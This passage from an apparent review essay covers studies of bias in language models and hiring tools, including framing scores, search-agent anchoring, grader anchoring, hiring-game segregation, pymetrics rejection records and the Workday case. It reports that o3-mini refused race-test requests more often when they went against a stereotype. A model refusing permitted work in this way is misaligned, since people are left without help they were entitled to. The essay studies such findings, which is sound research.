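Kraishan also reports that only anchoring, at +0.163, went in the same direction as in people. Framing averaged −0.336, and loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) were negative in all seven models. People rate a project higher when told that 80% of similar projects succeed than when told that 20% fail. A model with a reversed framing effect rates it higher when told about the failures, which is still a bias because the answer depends on the wording. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutral and into the opposite bias.

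A mistake in the sign could also explain the result. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and multiply by $k$. Kraishan's published formula uses the same $k$ but subtracts in the opposite order:

$$s=k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average treatment and control answers and $n$ is the number of options. In the framing test, the control prompt has the positive wording. Suppose a model rates a project 6 out of 7 after the positive wording and 4 after the negative one, as a person might. With $k=+1$, the original formula gives $(6-4)/6$, or +0.33, and Kraishan's gives $(4-6)/6$, or −0.33.

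Unless the scoring code corrects for this, an ordinary framing effect would appear as a reversed one. The reported effect is also close in size to the average of 0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found, although the two scores have different denominators. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that newer models behave differently from people.

The anchoring result has a separate weakness, because the formula leaves out the anchor's value and measures whether answers rose or fell after the extra question. That shift is a pull towards the anchor only if the anchor lay in the same direction from the original answer. The main finding about reasoning is safer because it uses the size of the shift and ignores the sign.

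### The newest models, with and without search

The most recent detailed results concern models that search for information before they answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Each world had 19 to 29 short documents, and a model had to search them and choose which to open.

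Xiao and Yu ran three experiments. In the first, the search results always contained one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer, and only their order changed. They call the effect anchoring, although the anchor is a document and not a number. In the second, the model's record showed either ten steps of fruitless work or an equally long neutral history, and they measured how often the model then changed its strategy. In the third, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows the harm in percentage points.

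| Model | Wrong document first: more wrong answers | Fruitless work: fewer changes of strategy | Wrong suggestion: fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | not run | excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
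| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The effect of order almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full and did not have to search. Only Qwen3-Next still showed an effect, of 7.5 points. This suggests that a model can pass a bias test that puts all the evidence in one prompt and still be biased when it has to gather the evidence itself. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty. The searching models had only three actions, enough to run one search and open two documents, and they saw only short previews of documents they had not opened.

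The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 where it did. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. After a wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models found opposing evidence much less often in their searches. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found it as often as before but still became less accurate.

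People are thought to persist with a failing plan partly because they feel responsible for it. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the models' results on fruitless work. Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they described the same work as someone else's, so the models may simply have continued the pattern in the prompt.

### Why the batteries disagree

Both of the older sets of tests included Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the results conflict. In the tests by Malberg and colleagues, the model scored 0.41 on anchoring and 0.01 on loss aversion. On the questions used by Bini and colleagues, it never made the anchoring error in 100 attempts and showed loss aversion in 88. Since the model is the same, the difference must come mostly from the tests.

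Familiarity is one likely reason. Bini and colleagues adapted their anchoring question from a famous 1974 experiment, so text about it, including explanations of the error, is probably in the training data. A question about a telecommunications company's budget with an anchor of 87% is less likely to be there. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites a study in which GPT-5 rated two things together as likelier than one of them in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. Either better reasoning or recognising the problem would produce such results. Familiarity can also make a model look more biased, if it remembers how most people answered.

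Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds solve part of this problem, because no model can have memorised facts about them. A model could still recognise the type of experiment.

Unlike Malberg and colleagues, Bini and colleagues also put both parts of a question in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately. This means a model could detect that the parts match and answer consistently. Three of the four large models still reversed their choice every time on the two-part question about gains and losses, which is more uniform than people are. Repetition of a well-known result could explain this uniformity.

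Such conflicts are more likely when a study uses few items. Asking GPT-4 the same question 100 times shows how reliably it answers that question, but not whether the result holds for other questions. Bini and colleagues had one item for most of their biases. Kraishan had five and treated the item as the unit of evidence, which is the right choice but leaves little statistical power. Loss aversion averaged −0.586 across those five items, with an interval from −0.914 to +0.031, so even an effect of that size could be due to chance in which items Kraishan drew.

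Details that should be irrelevant can also change the result. Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers are sensitive to labels such as "Case 1" or "(A)". If both the label and the wording differ between the control and treatment prompts, researchers can't separate their effects. Keeping the label the same makes the comparison fair, but the size of the effect might still depend on which label was used. Repeating each test with several labels and orders would show how much these details matter.

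Models sometimes don't make a choice when asked to, and researchers handle this differently. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave no direct answer in 90% of its first attempts at one task in *Just Be Human* (2026), which also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers repeated the question until they had 200 direct answers, so their data describe only the minority of occasions when the model made a choice. Xiao and Yu instead kept trials without a choice and counted them as not wrong. GLM-5 made no choice in 89% of their trials on document order, which limits how large its measured effect could be. Its effect of 7.6 points may therefore be small because it rarely chose, and the order could still strongly influence the choices it does make.

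## Simulated decisions in medicine, hiring, moral advice and grading

Matched prompts can show that a model's answer changes, but in most of them nobody depends on the answer. Simulated decisions are closer to real use. Researchers give a model a task that people might delegate to it, such as choosing between job applicants, and compare its decisions with those of people or with its own under other conditions. They can then ask who would be harmed by an error.

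### Moral advice that changes with the question

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" to a choice and also to its opposite. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The contradiction would be to answer "no" both when asked whether you leave the meeting to help and when asked whether you stay in the meeting rather than help.

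The first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 problems. Nine of the problems set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. The models recommended inaction in these dilemmas more often than people did.

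According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models favoured inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule. This suggests that the result above came from a preference for inaction itself, which psychologists call omission bias, rather than from respect for moral rules. Many classic dilemmas make the two hard to tell apart, because the action that helps more people also breaks a rule.

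In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "no" sometimes meant acting. This separates a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no", which look the same under a single wording. For example, a model might answer "no" to 80% of questions about whether to act and to 60% of questions about whether to refrain. It then recommends inaction 80% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The average of 60% is a mild preference for inaction, and the gap of 40 points comes from the tendency to say "no".

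Most of the models preferred inaction and tended to say "no". People had a weaker preference for inaction and no general tendency to say "no". Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report a shift in responses of 45% for the models and 5% for people. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in models on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. Their fourth study, which compares stages of training, suggests that the biases come from post-training.

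Only the tendency to say "no" can be called an error purely because it is inconsistent. The preference for inaction can't be, and the fact that people are less cautious than the models doesn't make people right. Advice that favours inaction harms whoever the action would have helped, such as the public when an employee decides not to report a danger, while advice that depends on the wording of the question can harm either side.

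Those models date from 2024, and not all models prefer inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, sacrificing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 99.2%. When the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge to save several people, GPT-4o answered "yes" 0% of the time and o1-mini 40.1%. But "yes" meant acting in both questions, so a preference for action can't be distinguished from a preference for answering "yes".

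### When the user reasons badly first

People often explain their situation before they ask for advice, and the explanation may be biased. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether such a bias carries over to the model. They took nine biases from the battery of Malberg and colleagues and ran each test with no earlier message, after a neutral message from the user, and after a message in which the user reasoned in a biased way. They paired each of the nine biases in the tests with each of nine in the messages, which gave 81 combinations, with 300 biased messages for each.

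The average absolute bias score was higher after a biased message than with no message in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051. GPT-4o scored 0.378 in both cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.393 to 0.330. But most of the increase came from having any earlier message, biased or not. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one, so the biased message raised its score less than the neutral one did.

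Users didn't pass on their particular bias either. A user who showed anchoring, for example, made the model no more prone to anchoring than a user who showed a different bias. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) was the only bias that rose consistently in all eight models, and it did so regardless of which bias the user had shown.

The scores don't measure direction, so they mix bias with noise. If an earlier message only made a model more erratic, its score would rise without the message shifting its judgements in any consistent direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scores from isolated prompts don't carry over to conversations, but weaker evidence that conversations make models more biased.

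The search experiments of Xiao and Yu suggest that a user who names a wrong answer does much more damage. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but a model could plausibly resist a user's poor reasoning and still defer to the user's conclusion.

### A grade that depends on the previous grade

Models also grade text, including text by other models. Companies use these graders to filter content and to decide whether a draft needs another revision. Developers use them to score answers for preference learning, so a grader's bias could affect the training of later models.

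Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In the control version, the prompt contained the task, the text and the criteria. The anchored version added a note that the text was a revision, along with the attempt number and a prior score chosen at random between 0 and 3.99. The table shows how the note changed the results.

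| Grader | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 (uncertain) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (uncertain) | +4.2 (uncertain) |

Some estimates are rough because the models graded only 20 texts, though they graded each one many times. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

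This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average grade of 5.00 without the note, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also given a prior score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so the drop looks more like a response to being told that the text had failed before than to the particular score. On a summary of another topic, however, the grade rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score.

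One could also defend the graders, since nobody told them that the score was random, and a genuine earlier grade would be evidence about the text. A human examiner might look harder at an essay that had already failed. But whoever runs the system may be relying on the second grade as an independent opinion. If it partly copies the first, agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right.

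A further experiment avoids this dispute because people had already determined the correct answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the incorrect ones, it corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% when it saw it. On the cases the older model had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a false label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

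So an early mistake becomes harder to reverse and keeps harming whoever it first affected, which could be a business whose legitimate campaign remains blocked or people who receive messages that the filter should have stopped. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier judgement removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 cases, but the instruction didn't reduce the shift in a test with a numerical grade.

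### Patients, stereotypes and the effort of reasoning

Errors in medical decisions can harm patients. In the lung cancer case that Wang and Redelmeier gave to GPT-4, the risk to a patient depended on how the case happened to be worded. Other medical researchers study whether some groups of patients regularly do worse.

Some of this research adapts the implicit association test from psychology. In the human version, people sort faces and words as quickly as they can using two keys. If they are faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, psychologists infer an automatic association. In one adaptation for models, researchers ask the model to place names such as Julia and Ben next to words such as "home" and "work", and count the stereotypical pairings.

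Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found such associations in all ten models they tested. The average bias score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, where zero means no bias. Stronger associations also predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This link is important because a medical choice can harm someone, unlike a word pairing. However, it is a correlation, and it would also appear if the same training text had shaped both the associations and the choices.

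Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens a model used in its reasoning before it answered, which is closer to the speed measured in the human test. They gave the model lists of words for two groups and two categories, then a rule for sorting a single name, such as Steve. The stereotypical rule put men under career and women under family, and the other rule reversed this. They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 phrasings of each question.

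OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average under the counter-stereotypical rule. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B also used more in most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer in the gender and race tests, and its reasoning often discussed whether the task was about bias.

The models also differed in when they refused to answer. Nearly all refusals came in the race tests. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came under the counter-stereotypical rule, while 84% of Claude's came under the stereotypical one. A system that behaved like o3-mini could therefore be less willing to help with a request because the request contradicts a stereotype, which would be a harm even if all its answers were correct.

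The token counts are harder to interpret. All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra reasoning may be a general response to instructions that run against familiar associations. Taking longer to sort the name Steve also doesn't harm anyone in itself. Lee and Lai suggest that the quality of reasoning might fall in counter-stereotypical cases, but they didn't test this on decisions about people.

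Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning removes the bias. Jia and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, though results depended on the model and the type of bias. These reductions don't contradict Lee and Lai, because a model might write more when it is overriding an association, and then give a less stereotypical answer.

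### How a hiring model develops a preference between equal groups

All the biases so far could come from human text or human feedback. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for one that couldn't have been in the training text, because the groups were invented. They adapted a game that psychologists had run with people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 vacancies. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of the invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The model picks one, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. Every candidate has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but the model isn't told this.

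The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up concentrated in particular types. If $p_g(j)$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that are in job type $j$, the stratification index for one game is

$$\mathrm{SI}=2-\frac14\sum_{g}H(p_g),\qquad H(p_g)=-\sum_{j}p_g(j)\log_2 p_g(j)$$

The entropy $H$ is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all in one type. The index therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and ten random hires are rarely spread evenly.

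People scored 0.84, while the leading model of each family and the reasoning models together averaged 1.39. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 without reasoning first, and o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, although such models usually do better on standard tests of stereotyping.

A preference can develop in a few steps:

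1. A doctor's post comes up. The model knows nothing about the groups and picks, say, a Tufa.
2. The hire probably succeeds, since nine in ten do.
3. At the next similar vacancy, the model has one good result for the Tufa and none for anyone else, so it picks a Tufa again.
4. The evidence for the Tufa grows. The model learns nothing about the other groups in this kind of job, because it only sees results for people it hires.
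5. If a hire fails, the model may switch to another group and never return, which leaves the first group with a bad record based on one case.

A model that stays with a group until a hire fails would fill all ten vacancies of one type from the first group it tries if the first nine hires succeed. The probability of that is $0.9^9$, or 39%.

This behaviour doesn't lower the employer's average score, because any sequence of choices earns 36 points out of 40 on average. It does harm the Weki who can't become a doctor. The usual tests of judgement would miss this harm because they look for worse or inconsistent answers.

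Balanced training text wouldn't prevent it either. An editor can even out how often a corpus links women and men with medicine, but no corpus describes the Tufa. The preference forms during the game because the model has a general tendency to repeat what worked, and that tendency would apply equally to real groups that the corpus treated evenly. Pretraining could still influence the preference if it affects how readily a model tries unfamiliar options, but that would require a change to the text other than balancing it.

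Wu and colleagues checked whether the models were simply reacting to the invented names by measuring how much a group's jobs differed between repeated games, where 0 means no difference. Models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which the researchers take as evidence that each game produced its own pattern. This is only partly convincing, because a model that put each group entirely into one type of job, chosen afresh each game, would score about 0.75. The score was 0.48 for o3 and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning, so part of their pattern recurred. The prompt always listed the four groups in the same order, which may have contributed to the recurrence.

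Changing the reward reduced segregation the most. In one version, the mayor paid a bonus of $1/(1+n)$ for each hire, where $n$ is the number of people from that group already hired for that type of job. Ten hires from one group then earn a total bonus of 2.9, while ten spread as evenly as possible earn 6.7. With this bonus, every model except Gemini segregated less than random hiring would. Asking the model to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, helped much less. If candidates really do differ, for example in education, insisting on variety can mean fewer successful hires.

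### Arbitrary answers and patterned costs

The tendency to answer "no" makes advice unreliable, but by itself it gives no group worse advice than another. An arbitrary error can become unfair if the irrelevant feature that triggers it is more common in one group. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when given survival figures and 12% when given mortality figures. If one hospital gave survival figures to 80% of its patients and another gave them to 20%, the model would recommend surgery to about 62% of patients at the first hospital and 25% at the second. If the hospitals served different communities, the framing effect would produce a gap between those communities, even though the model had no information about anyone's race or income.

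The hiring game shows the reverse. Within one game, a whole group loses access to a type of job, but over many games different groups lose out and some of the differences cancel out. Whether a real system would be unfair therefore depends on how many decisions share one history. A thousand employers with separate records might each disadvantage a different group, while one recruitment service with a single shared record could shut the same group out everywhere.

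Simulations also leave out the people who use the advice. Maier told Dolan that their research had not examined how users react to the models' recommendations. A doctor might overrule a bad recommendation, or follow it because it matches a first impression. The hiring game also gives the model only a group name for each candidate. When Wu and colleagues ran a similar game about resettling refugees and added each person's age and education, most models came close to random allocation, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.6. A real employer has far more information about each applicant but waits months to learn whether a hire worked out, which leaves fewer chances to correct a false impression. Real hiring records capture these conditions, but the candidates in them are rarely known to be equally good.

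## Records of deployed systems and of the people who use them

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications obtained from pymetrics, a company that sells screening tools to employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people applied through its platform for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The tool uses classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, rather than a language model. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. An applicant who scores above 0.5 gets a recommendation. On average, 42% of applications don't get one. Bommasani and colleagues count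 these as rejections because a typical position attracts 2,404 applications, too many to read.

### How pooling hid the disparities

US regulators say a selection method has an "adverse impact" when it passes one group at a much lower rate than another. They test for this with the four-fifths rule, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant.

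Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. The test for chance uses the overall rate, 0.525:

$$z=\frac{0.60-0.45}{\sqrt{0.525\times0.475\times\left(\frac1{100}+\frac1{100}\right)}}\approx 2.12$$

This exceeds the required 1.96, so the tool fails. With 40 applicants in each group and the same two rates, $z$ would be 1.34 and the tool would pass.

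US guidance assesses adverse impact separately for each job. Using that approach, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. They found no adverse impact when they pooled all the positions. The tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had also reported no adverse impact earlier.

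Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, gives these figures as shares of people, but in the paper 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. Most of these applicants didn't lose a recommendation as a result. If the tool had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in those positions, about 11,500 more Black applications and 29,300 more Asian ones would have gone forward, or 7% and 4% of each group's applications, respectively.

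Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Say it recommends 80% of them for the warehouse and 40% for finance, and 60% of White applicants for both. If each group sends equal numbers to the two jobs, both average 60%, which hides the gap in finance. In the actual data, only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so pooling probably hid gaps more by averaging large ones with many small ones than by cancelling opposite ones. The choice of method matters in practice because New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and its official example of the calculation appears to merge data from different employers.

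### Rejected everywhere

Many employers bought from the same vendor, so Bommasani and colleagues also looked for people whom the tool rejected every time. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is far above chance but only about 20 people.

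Some employers shared a model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by any other using the same model, but this affected few applicants. More often, different models used the same game results, because the platform stores a person's results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. One poor session can therefore count against someone for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and each applicant passed at least 52, so it seems that nobody would have been rejected by every model. But people apply for only some kinds of job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that shared applicants with the ones a person had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent of each other, 10 applications would have been enough.

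For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is limited because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits the finding.

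The disparities between racial groups don't depend on such a measure, but they aren't evidence of biased reasoning either. If one group had less practice with online games, a classifier could reject more of that group's members while applying the same rule to everyone. The employees a client chose as examples might also have been unrepresentative. The records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Adverse impact also isn't proof of illegal discrimination. The classifiers weren't trained on a text corpus, so no change to pretraining would have affected them.

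The finding about shared tools is more relevant to language models. In the hiring game with invented groups, exclusion came from a model's own earlier choices, but the pymetrics records suggest that people can be rejected repeatedly just because many employers rely on the same source of evidence. The same could happen to applicants if many employers used the same language model.

### A language model as interviewer

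*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered about 70,000 applications. Some applicants were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by a voice agent built on a language model, and some could choose. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

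| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Still employed after one month, among those who accepted an offer | 56.5% | 60.1% |

Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports the first three rows as relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

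The agent covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicted an offer in human interviews. But technical faults disrupted 7% of its interviews, and 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. Applicants found it less natural, though 78% of those who had a choice picked it. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review its interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

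Differences in grading could explain part of the rise in offers. Recruiters scored their own interviews in one group and recordings of the agent's interviews in the other, and they may be harsher on people they have met. But if they had merely lowered their standards for the second group, more of those hires should have left early, and fewer did. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), an updated version of the study, also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

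The evidence on fairness is much weaker. In a survey completed by only 14% of the people invited, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the agent (62 reports) said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person (22 reports). Applicants can notice a rude question but not whether an equally good candidate of another gender got a better score. The averages in the table also don't show whether women and men gained equally.

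Most importantly, the agent gathered information and did not choose anyone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) covers a real recruitment platform where the software did choose, by matching candidates to jobs. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. The two studies are compatible because a system that asks everyone the same questions can still rank the answers badly.

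### Whether people follow biased advice

A biased recommendation harms an applicant only if someone acts on it. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington (2025). The value of that review depends on how often people overrule the tool.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two candidates were White men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four good résumés were of similar quality. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other, and the study measured how often White candidates were the majority.

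Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations. For the moderate bias towards White candidates, they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred these candidates when ranking résumés. They reversed the rates for the opposite bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Favoured White candidates | Participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
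| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to choose mostly White candidates after advice that favoured only non-White candidates. Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to make participants select candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

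The design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to choose among them. They also had little time and no responsibility for the person hired. A recruiter who can see that the recommended candidate is weaker might behave differently.

Research from other settings suggests that people sometimes resist algorithmic advice. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations. The recruiters in their own study gave the interview score less weight when the AI agent had conducted the interview. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on jobs with fewer applications, in which people shortlisted 18–31% of the applicants a tool had ranked in the bottom half.

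Recruiters can change the outcome even if they only partly resist a tool's recommendations. The invented tool recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If recruiters shortlist exactly the applicants it recommends, the ratio stays at 0.75. If they also shortlist a quarter of the other applicants in each group, the shortlisting rates become 70% and about 59%, and the ratio rises to 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the tool hasn't changed.

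### The Workday case and the EU's duty on training data

The best-known lawsuit over such tools also concerns who is responsible for the final decision. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims in the case (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

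On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results from employers that had switched on the features and from those that hadn't. That proves little, because the results were rejection or silence, which is how most job applications end. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates between the two groups of employers.

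The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the 15,000 claimants would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The case is not yet evidence about bias in large language models, because the court has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate and matching a résumé to a job posting doesn't require such a model.

The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent such harm before a system reaches the market. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. This duty was due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to The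 AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026).

This kind of examination is practical for a tool like the one from pymetrics, because the provider can check which employees served as examples. It is much harder for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, and a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model may never see the pretraining text. Counting how often groups appear in that text also wouldn't reveal a framing effect.

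### Why records and simulations can disagree

The same hiring tool can look fair in a simulation and biased in hiring records, or the reverse. A tool that gives identical résumés the same score whatever the name, but deducts points for gaps in employment, will pass every matched test. It may still fail the four-fifths rule if the women who apply have more gaps than the men. Another tool might deduct points for female names, but if the women who apply are better qualified on average, their selection rate could equal the men's. The records would then look fair even though each woman scored lower than an equally qualified man.

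Matched tests are therefore better at showing that a tool responds to something it should ignore. Records show who applies, how often the same tool assesses the same person, and how recruiters use its advice. A test of a single decision could not have found the people whom pymetrics' models rejected everywhere they applied. Neither method shows which stage of training produced a bias.

Researchers with access to a deployed tool can combine the two methods. Bommasani and colleagues could see how pymetrics' models would score applicants for jobs they had never applied for, because the models always give the same score to the same game results. With similar access to a deployed language model, researchers could submit matched résumés and follow the recruiters' decisions. Vendors rarely allow this, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that their findings may make other companies less willing to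 share data.

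## Experiments that separate the stages of training

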